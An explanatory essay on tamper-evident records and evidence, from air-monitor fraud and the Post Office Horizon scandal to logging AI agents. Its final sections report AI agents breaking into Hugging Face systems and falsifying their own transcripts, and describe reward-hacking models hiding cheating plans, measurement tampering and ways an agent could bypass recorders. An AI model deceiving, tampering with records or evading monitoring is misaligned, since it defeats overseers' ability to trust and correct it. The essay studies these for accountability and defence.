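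On 15 June 2017 the court in the Chang'an case sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system. It reasoned that the sampler was part of the system and that blocking it made the system malfunction. Two officials from Yanliang also went to prison. Spain has similarly treated falsifying tachograph data as forging official documents since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, according to Trans.info.

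The false readings were already online when the ministry discovered the fraud, and they also went into the national air-quality rankings for 74 cities. Two staff members had deleted footage from the station's security cameras, but they could not change the readings that neighbouring stations had already sent.

### What a second measurement adds

A stronger signature makes it harder to change a reading after the device has signed it. A second measurement tests the reading itself, because a cheat has to falsify both sources so that they agree. In Xi'an, the cheat would have had to get cotton into several stations at the same hours, or lower one station's readings so slightly that they stayed within the normal differences between neighbourhoods. Such a small reduction would also have limited how much he gained. The test-ban network gets similar protection by comparing stations around the world.

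The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two sources are independent. The staff in Chang'an did not run the neighbouring stations, whereas the same haulier controls both a truck's motion sensor and its satellite receiver. Someone who pays €3,000 to have one altered may pay a little more to have both altered, or jam the satellite signal and attribute the lost signal to a tunnel. Records kept outside the truck are harder for the haulier to alter. In 2019 ILT began using software to compare tachograph data with other information about the haulier, and it describes the method as affordable.

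Two sources can also conflict when nobody has tampered with either. On a ferry, a truck's satellite position changes while its wheels stand still and the driver really is resting. An inspector who sees the conflict knows it needs explaining, but needs a third record, such as the ferry ticket, to find out which source to believe.

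## Records in court, from the eyeWitness app to the Post Office's Horizon system

An inspector who doubts a tachograph can look for a ferry ticket or a roadside measurement to check it against, but a court usually has only the records that the two sides bring, and one side may control the machine that made them.

A party that offers a digital record normally has to show that it is relevant, that no rule excludes it, and that it is authentic, meaning it is what the party claims. The standard for authenticity is low. A prosecutor who offers a spreadsheet as a shop's transactions for May only has to give the judge reason to believe that it came from the shop's system. The jury separately decides whether the figures in it are right.

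### Keeping custody of a laptop

Suppose police suspect a bookkeeper of deleting invoices from her office laptop. Investigators typically take five steps:

1. **Seize.** An officer notes the time, place and serial number, cuts the laptop off from any network so that nobody can wipe it remotely, and seals it in a numbered bag.
2. **Copy.** An examiner connects the drive through a write blocker, a device that lets data out but not in. She copies every bit, including the space that deleted files used to occupy.
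3. **Hash.** She hashes the drive and the copy, checks that the two hashes match, and writes the value down.
4. **Store.** She puts the laptop back under seal and works on a second copy.
5. **Log each access.** Everyone who handles the laptop or opens the copy records their name, the time and the reason.

The defence can later hash its own copy and compare the result with the examiner's note. This works well for the copy, but a second hash of the original drive can differ even if nobody has touched it, because a solid-state drive may clear deleted data by itself whenever it has power. Many examiners have used MD5, an older hash function for which researchers can produce collisions, or different files with the same hash. Someone could prepare two such files in advance, but nobody has a practical way to alter an existing file and keep its MD5 hash.

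Somebody might rewrite the access log too, so a police force could keep it as an append-only log and give the tree heads to the defence or the court.

### Certificates in place of witnesses

In US federal courts, a technician once had to explain such steps to the judge in person. Since December 2017, two rules have allowed a written certificate instead. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, a storage medium or a file, if a qualified person certifies that "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy. In practice, that person certifies that the hashes match. According to JD Supra, the rule largely removes the need to pay a forensic expert to testify.

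Rule 902(13) covers machine-generated records. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Federal Rules of Evidence* requires a certificate that the process or system "produces an accurate result". Joseph points out in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate takes the same form as one for business records, but the person certifying need not show that a business routinely kept the record. Under both rules, the other side must get notice before trial so that it can prepare a challenge.

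An article on LexBlog gives the example of proving that someone connected a USB device to a computer. Windows lists such devices in its registry, a database of settings. The certificate would have to describe how the system makes these entries, why the process gives an accurate result, and how the printout reflects the registry's contents.

Neither certificate settles the case. According to the committee's notes on the rules, the other side can still object on other grounds, such as hearsay. The bookkeeper's lawyer could accept that the copy matches the drive and still argue that a colleague used the bookkeeper's password, that the laptop's clock was wrong, or that someone changed files in the days before the examiner hashed them. The lawyer could also ask what the prosecution left out, since a hash covers only the file that an examiner copied and can't show whether there was a second laptop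 that nobody seized.

The maker of one certificate vouches for a hash comparison, which anyone can repeat in minutes, while the maker of the other gives an opinion that a large accounting system produces accurate results, which few outsiders can test.

### An app that takes custody at capture

The eyeWitness to Atrocities app hashes pictures and videos almost immediately after they are taken. The International Bar Association, a worldwide body of lawyers, launched it in 2015 for people who document war crimes. Users must take pictures and videos inside the app and cannot import or edit files. The app adds the time and satellite position to each file, along with nearby phone masts and wireless networks as a check on the location. It then hashes the file and stores it encrypted, separately from the phone's ordinary pictures.

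The user next sends the file to a secure server, where the organization keeps the original and records who has access. She can keep a copy to publish, and the hash shows whether a copy still matches the original. Press cameras that follow the C2PA standard instead attach the proof to the file, so the proof doesn't depend on a central store. A court that receives eyeWitness footage has to trust the organization, but it can also call someone from there to explain the record. In *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities*, Wendy Betts, the project's director, told TRIAL International that the effort of filming is wasted if there is a gap anywhere later in the chain.

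The app does not prevent recapture or staged scenes, and someone with full control of a phone can feed its programs a false position.

### The Bukavu trial of 2018

On 21 September 2018, a military tribunal in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, convicted two commanders of the FDLR, a rebel militia, of murder and torture as crimes against humanity. They had attacked the villages of Kamananga and Lumenje in May 2012. TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019) reports 48 deaths, and *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* explains that the militiamen believed the villagers supported a rival group.

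Both men received life sentences. The tribunal also ordered them to pay victims who had joined the case, including $25,000 for each murder and $15,000 for each person tortured, according to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*. The evidence included photographs and videos taken with the app. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* calls the case the first in the country in which video was submitted as incriminating evidence. WITNESS worked on the case with eyeWitness and TRIAL International, so these accounts come mostly from organizations that helped secure the convictions.

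The attacks took place three years before the app existed, so nobody could have filmed them with it. Its pictures could show only what was left years later, such as graves, damaged houses or scars, and confirm where and when they were taken. That can support a witness who says that the militia buried the dead at a certain spot. The tribunal needed other evidence, above all the testimony of survivors, to establish who gave the orders, who carried them out, and that the killings were part of a wider attack on civilians.

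By early 2026, users of the eyeWitness app had recorded more than 85,000 photographs, videos and sound recordings, according to the blog Human Rights Defenders. The organization behind the app had prepared more than 104 dossiers for bodies such as the United Nations and the International Criminal Court. The blog also mentions the commercial court and the district administrative court in Kharkiv, Ukraine. Neither tries criminal cases, so the footage there probably supported claims about war damage.

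Most of the work comes after capture. The app can authenticate a thousand videos of shelled buildings in a day, but people still have to work out what each one shows. Reviewers had spent more than 55,000 hours on the material, or roughly 40 minutes per item.

### How Horizon protected its records

The Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its British branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as their own businesses, entered each sale, payment and cash delivery at the counter. Horizon then calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. *Foundation Report*, an expert report on the system by Worden and Emery, noted that if a branch held less, the subpostmaster typically had to make up the difference personally, and that everyone therefore needed highly accurate figures.

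Horizon had an audit store that used several of the tools of tamper-evident logging. Records passed through it in four stages:

1. The counter gave each record the next number in a sequence and sent it to a data centre.
2. The system copied the records into archive files. It hashed each file and stored the hash, which Fujitsu called a seal, separately.
3. When the Post Office wanted data for a case, it sent Fujitsu a request, called an Audit Record Query, for a given branch and period.
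4. Fujitsu's staff retrieved the files, recalculated the seals and looked for gaps in the numbering. They then extracted the transactions into spreadsheets and supplied them with a witness statement.

A later version, Horizon Online, which replaced the original in 2010, also signed the records at the counter.

The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, which made it the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, while the company that had built Horizon supplied the technical evidence. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Courts had convicted 90 in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Someone who trusted Horizon could take the rise as proof that it was catching thieves whom the old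 paper accounts had missed, but the rise was equally a reason to examine the new software.

### What the High Court found in 2019

A group of 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office. After a trial devoted to Horizon, the judge ruled in their favour in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019). He found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the first version of Horizon Online, in use until 2017, did not justify the Post Office's confidence either. In both, he found a material risk that a software fault had caused a shortfall in a branch's accounts. He considered the version introduced in 2017 far more robust.

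One of the faults is named after Dalmellington, the Scottish town where a subpostmaster moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller outreach branch in 2015. When she recorded its arrival, the screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the same delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 received when only £8,000 had arrived, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu searched five years of records and found 112 similar duplicates, most of which had been corrected at the time.

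Another fault affected about 60 branches in 2010. If a clerk cancelled at a certain point while balancing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the screen but stayed in the Post Office's central accounts. Notes of a meeting that year list possible remedies. One was for Fujitsu to write a correcting entry into the branch's accounts, and the notes warn that this might raise questions about tampering.

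Fraser found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, change and delete branch data remotely, and that they had done so. They could do this without telling the subpostmaster. In the original Horizon, they could also insert a transaction at the branch's own counter, where it could appear under the subpostmaster's identity. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about this remote access. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible, and had to correct its account during the litigation.

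Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), the barristers who won the case, concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case with carefully prepared evidence. The experts on both sides also had Fujitsu's internal records of known errors and support calls, which earlier defendants had lacked. Much of what the court learned about the faults came from these records rather than from the audit store.

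### Why an intact record could be wrong

The seals could show that nobody had altered an archive file since the system stored it. At Dalmellington, the branch received only one delivery of £8,000, but an intact file would contain four, each with its own number and no gap in the sequence, and would pass every check.

The shortfall existed only in Horizon's calculation. An auditor who counted the cash at such a branch would find £24,000 less than Horizon expected, which would seem to confirm a theft. It was more useful to check the accounts of the subpostmaster's main branch, which had sent the money and would show £8,000 going out only once.

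Remote insertion is a separate problem because it concerns who created a record. If a Fujitsu engineer added a transaction before the system archived the day's records, the audit store protected it like any other entry. A later reader could be sure that the transaction was unchanged, but not that the subpostmaster had made it. Distinguishing the engineer's entries from the subpostmaster's would have required either a branch signing key that Fujitsu's staff could not use or a log of the support centre's actions that the centre could not edit.

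The court also saw extracts rather than the full record. A spreadsheet listed transactions but not the frozen screen, the fault that other branches had reported that week, or the engineer's connection to the counter. A hash match between the spreadsheet and the archive would not have supplied these details.

Even so, having the archive was better than not having it. Some branches had used an earlier program called Capture, which was also likely to have been faulty, according to a report by the consultants Kroll. It ran between 1992 and 2000 on separate computers, with data on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, one of the campaigners who exposed it, told the House of Lords that the Post Office at first had no information about the system, and that he and others had to reconstruct how it worked with help from people who came forward. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill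 Debate* (2026).

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required a party relying on a computer record to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that either it had been working properly or any fault had not affected the record.

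The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69. The Post Office had pressed for repeal because, according to the Law Gazette, it worried that prosecutions might fail just because the evidence did not meet the technical requirements. Parliament repealed section 69 without replacing it, so the courts fell back on a presumption from common law, the law that judges make.

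The case for the presumption is mostly practical. Nearly every prosecution now involves a phone, a payment record or a camera. If the prosecution had to prove that each one was reliable, a defendant could delay an ordinary shoplifting trial by disputing the till's reliability. In 2024 the government argued that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Parallel Parliament records Baroness Kidron quoting that passage to the Lords. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry has since repeated the concern about delay. Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, the law can hardly exempt it from scrutiny.

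The main objection is that a defendant can rarely produce the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. The company that runs the system holds the error records, the source code and the list of people with remote access. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites the trial of Seema Misra, a Surrey subpostmaster whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010. Misra blamed Horizon and had an expert witness, but her defence did not receive the records that would have revealed the faults. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. In the Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases, and Lord Arbuthnot argued that computer evidence is a form of hearsay, which courts normally treat with caution.

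Bringing section 69 back would not necessarily have saved Misra. Someone who certifies that a system works properly risks little if nobody gets to see the records behind the certificate. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. Fujitsu's witness statements kept using section 69's wording long after its repeal. One employee included it in his statement for the 2019 trial, and it turned out to come from a template.

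Some reformers therefore want more than a certificate. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby proposes regular reliability tests for software, like the annual roadworthiness test for cars, and accreditation for the testers. The lawyer Stephen Mason told Computer Weekly that he wants a code of practice for judges and lawyers, which people with technical knowledge would keep up to date. Probable Futures, an academic research project, recommends sorting evidence into three tiers and placing the burden on the prosecution, but warns that training judges and others will be expensive.

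The Horizon trial suggests a cheaper first step, which is to require prosecutors who rely on a system's output to disclose its known faults, its error reports for the period and a log of remote access. Any well-run support centre already keeps much of this. A small shop's till might have no such records, and the court could then decide how much weight to give its output.

### Reform and redress in 2026

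Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute (2025), it wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The distinction would spare prosecutors from having to prove that every camera works, but it is hard to draw. Horizon recorded what clerks entered and also calculated what they owed. The duplicate deliveries at Dalmellington looked like recorded events, but the software had created three of the four. A phone's software also helps produce its photographs.

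In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), but Chakrabarti withdrew it after the debate, as Parallel Parliament records. When the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, meant to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, rather than a new law. Beamish suspected that the government had set its consultation aside as "too hard to deal with". Kidron called the plan a quick fix and asked how a defendant would get access to the system that had produced the evidence against her.

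In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a Rule 707 for conclusions drawn by machines. A party that offers such output without an expert witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, including reliable methods. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee reviewed the proposal again on 7 May 2026, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The rule is likely to matter most for AI systems that interpret evidence. It might not cover a ledger like Horizon's, since a list of transactions is not the kind of thing an expert testifies to.

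Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute on 24 May 2024. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, an average of about £120,000 each, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. The government has also ordered an independent investigation of Capture, the software that branches used before Horizon. The Capture convictions still stand unless a court overturns them individually, and in March the Post Office was opposing the first appeal.

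The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact, in July 2025. The inquiry was still under way in June 2026, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. In August 2025, news broke that the courts service had covered up a fault in its own software. Solicitors Journal reports that the fault had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden.

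## Logs of what AI agents do

Horizon's archive recorded transactions but not the actions of the engineers who could insert them. Investigators face a similar problem with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools to do things like search files, run programs or make payments. A person gives the instruction, but the model chooses the actions, another program may store the passwords, and an outside service carries out the request.

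### What an agent's log contains

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A full log of one payment would contain four kinds of entry:

- **Inputs:** the manager's instruction and the invoice that the agent read.
- **Tool calls:** the request to the bank to pay €4,200 into a certain account.
- **Outputs:** the bank's reply and the agent's report to the manager.
- **Reasoning text:** the working that the model wrote out before it acted.

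*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the point at which a system should check whose authority the agent is using. The tool call is also the natural place to make a record, because it is where a plan begins to have effects outside the model. If an agent transfers money, the bank can confirm the call from its own records. Nobody can confirm the agent's reasoning text this way, although it may be the only log entry that suggests why the agent chose that account.

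### Where the recorder sits

A recorder's position determines what it can see and who can interfere with it.

| Position | What it can record | Who could evade or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's own process | everything, including reasoning text | an agent or intruder that controls the process |
| In the operating system | files opened, programs started, network connections | anyone with administrator rights |
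| At a gateway between agent and tools | each request and each reply | the gateway's operator, or an agent that finds another route |
| At the outside service | the requests that arrive there | the service's operator |

Operating-system recorders catch actions that an agent fails to report. But *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) points out that they work at too low a level to show which task an action belonged to or who approved it. The standard Linux recorder, auditd, also writes plain text files that an administrator can edit unnoticed.

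A gateway works best if it alone holds the passwords for the tools, because the agent then has to go through it to use them. If the paying agent can find the bank password in a file, it can pay the supplier directly and the gateway will have no record of the payment. The agent also must not be able to administer the gateway, since it could then switch off the recording.

### Agent Flight Recorder

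Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a recorder for disputes in which neither side trusts the other's logs. Each entry has fields for the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, and its effects. Further fields identify the documents the agent had read, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The recorder then protects the entry in four steps:

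1. It intercepts the tool call and writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
2. It can encrypt the content and store it separately. A short record with a hash of the content joins a hash chain.
3. After every 100 records it builds a tree with top hash Mₜ and computes Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁), which links the batch to the one before.
4. It publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

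The blockchain does the same job as Surety's newspaper notice.

In tests with 10,000 artificial events, the recorder typically added 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272, so 100,000 events would need about 51 MB. Real tool calls can return whole web pages, and keeping those would take far more space. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to sign the blockchain transaction. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Tests of the delay on real agent runs covered only 38 events in total.

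The researchers also edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in the log. The hash chain alone did not detect an edit or deletion of the last entry, but the tree did. Only the published hashes revealed a second version of the log. These results mainly confirm that the hashes work as intended. A more practical finding is that a search by field returned only the entry for the rule check behind a harmful action, whereas a text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant.

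Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log, and someone can suppress an event within a batch without breaking any link between batches. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can attest to its software, which would make it harder for an operator to disable the recording secretly. As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, entries written after an intruder takes over the machine are not trustworthy. Lost content cannot be recovered from the published hash.

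### A recorder for personal computers

Zhang's recorder, PunkGo, is meant for people who run agents on their own machines, where no company keeps a log for them. It is an ordinary program, not part of the operating system, though Zhang calls it a kernel. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the action is within the agent's permissions and budget, adds it to the kind of tree that Certificate Transparency uses, and returns a receipt. The owner can make certain actions wait for approval.

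On a desktop PC, the median delay was 0.7 milliseconds for reads and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions. The program handled around 400 actions per second. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries was only 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the program first loaded every hash in the tree. This also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in just over three months, so the program needs to load only the hashes each proof requires, as Zhang proposes.

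PunkGo does not protect against someone with full administrator rights, who can stop the program, change the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is normally the owner. The log can therefore help an owner who distrusts her agent, but it would not convince a bank that distrusts the owner unless she had regularly given the tree heads to someone else.

PunkGo also records what agents claim to have done. An agent runs a command outside PunkGo and then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format but not that they belong to real files. Zhang compares this to certificate logs, which record the certificates an authority issued, whether or not it should have issued them. Comparing the claims with an operating-system record could expose false ones, but someone would first have to work out which low-level events belong to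 each action.

Zhang's proof that the log is complete covers only actions that PunkGo accepts. In one test, an agent tried five times to change something outside its permitted area. PunkGo blocked all five attempts and recorded none. Zhang chose this deliberately and says that logging refusals could be an option. An investigator would probably want refusals logged, because repeated attempts to get past a limit are often the first sign of trouble.

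### Records lost under load

A log can also lose entries when nobody is attacking it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's commands and appends each decision and result to a file. The log was complete when one process wrote at a time, but 9.66% of the records were lost when two wrote at once. The loss rose to 21.93% with four processes and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were damaged.

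Jing fixed this by making each process lock the file, write its record in one piece and force it onto the disk before the next process could start. After that, no test lost any records, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The reading software also skipped damaged lines without warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

Hashes would not have revealed these losses, because the records disappeared before they joined a chain. Numbering each event before writing it would at least have left gaps in the sequence. Agent Flight Recorder and PunkGo avoid the problem by sending every entry through a single writer, which limits their speed.

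The log also became slower to search as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Jing changed the software to read backwards from the end, which cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. But in a longer test with mixed requests, the slowest searches became about 30% slower, and an attacker could slow the system down by requesting very old records. Delays measured on an empty log therefore mean little for a system that has run for months, as Jing notes of some of the paper's own figures.

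### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The reports published in August show what investigators can do with a large but imperfect set of agent records.

Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI could not have edited and which contained more than 17,000 recorded events, according to The Record.

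The investigators' records had several defects:

- They did not capture a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only after METR had pointed out gaps in the earlier ones.
- METR had to reconstruct the timestamps in its charts, which may contain small errors.
- Agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts in places, though METR found only small-scale changes.

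A tamper-evident log would have helped with the timestamps and shown whether anyone had altered a transcript later. It would not have corrected an entry that was false when the recorder received it. To correct such an entry, the investigators would have needed a second record from somewhere the agents could not reach, such as a gateway or the system that received the command.

As with the false certificates for 1.1.1.1, having the records did not lead to a quick response. OpenAI states in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, during earlier activity by agents in the same type of test. Staff traced the alert to the test and decided they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected server offline and preserved its storage, but incident managers did not recognize the importance of its contents. OpenAI noticed the activity connected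 with the break-in only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

The records were also hard to analyze. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI on the analysis and its experiments. Hugging Face's security team also tried to analyze its logs with AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

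Even a perfect log would not have shown what caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need to interview staff and search the training data to find out how often something similar had happened before. A log could not show whether the staff who saw the first alert made a reasonable decision with what they knew, because that depends on what the company had told them to look for.

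### The diamond in the vault

An AI system that controls equipment can also make a sensor's readings misleading without altering its records. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment in which an AI operates a vault that holds a diamond, and people judge its plans by what the cameras show. Someone steals the diamond, but the camera still shows it in place because a picture of it is now in front of the lens. If training rewards the AI for plans that look good on camera, a plan that leads to this outcome earns the same reward as one that protects the diamond.

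A signature on the image would reveal whether the AI had replaced the file after capture, but not whether it had put a fake image in front of the camera, as with the photograph held in front of an inspector's camera. A scale under the diamond would add a second measurement, but an AI that controls everything in the room might also put a weight on the scale. In Xi'an, the neighbouring air monitors exposed the fraud because the people who used the cotton did not control those monitors.

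A signed log of the AI's commands to its machinery might help more than a signed picture, because it would include the command that moved the false picture into place. But a person would have to understand what that command did. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with plans too complicated for people to follow, so they asked how to train a model to report what it knows about the diamond. In training, where people can check the answers, such a model would give the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two models differ only when the video is misleading, and the researchers found no method that was sure to produce the one that reports what it knows.

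Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues later turned the problem into tests by building four text datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). In each, a program has to tell whether an outcome really happened or something tampered with the measurements of it. The researchers' detection methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but left much room for improvement.

By 2025, researchers were finding such behaviour in real training. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a model that planned, in its reasoning text, to get round the tests of its code. When they trained a model not to write such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. Reasoning text is therefore useful evidence, but a log that shows no plan to cheat is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat, especially if the developer has trained the model on how its reasoning should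 look. In the falsified transcripts of July 2026, the agents went further and tampered with the record itself.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and those in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers would not normally be covered.

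These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a dispute like the one over Horizon, where the court in 2019 examined faults from 2010.

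The Act does not require tamper evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 prescribes no cryptographic method, so an ordinary text file that the operator can edit could meet the requirement to record events. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter how a system works, but does not stop an operator from rewriting its own log. Jing cites a control that comes closer, AU-9 in a US catalogue of security controls, which calls for protecting audit records from unauthorized change and deletion.

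After an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, experts from companies, governments and universities made auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Authorized people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did and decided. Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, and the organizations that use agents should make the logs tamper-evident. The principles are not binding, and the text of the AI Act does not yet support the experts' view that regulators are converging on tamper-evident logs as a common standard.

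### The privacy cost of a complete log

An agent that pays invoices may search a manager's mailbox to find one. A complete log of that search would contain messages from employees, customers and relatives who never used the agent, and perhaps passwords. An intruder who gets into the log may find more there than in any single system the agent uses.

Agent Flight Recorder limits this risk by encrypting each event's content with its own key. The operator derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. An auditor investigating three events in a thousand can receive three keys and read the content of only those events. But a court that obtains a batch key can read all 100 events in the batch. Some details, such as the time and the name of the tool, remain readable without any key, so the record of a call to a medical database at 3 am may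 still reveal a good deal.

People in the EU can in many cases ask an organization to erase their personal data, but removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the proofs. Both designs instead destroy the key needed to read the entry and leave the unreadable entry in place. In Agent Flight Recorder, anyone with the batch key can derive an event's key again, so the operator has to destroy the batch key too. Before doing so, it has to find another way to protect the keys of any events it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies data protection law.

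The hash left behind can also reveal what a short entry said. Agent Flight Recorder hashes the unencrypted content, so a short entry can be guessed from its hash, just as a single temperature reading can. Zhang proposes hashing the encrypted content instead, which would prevent this, but has not yet built it.

The hardest choice is whether to log reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it may expose private data or trade secrets, its form varies between models, and some AI companies may forbid customers to log it. Yet METR relied on it to examine why agents had joined in the attack. METR's private report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. An operator could encrypt the reasoning text under a separate key and release it only after a serious incident, but only if the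 AI company supplied the text.
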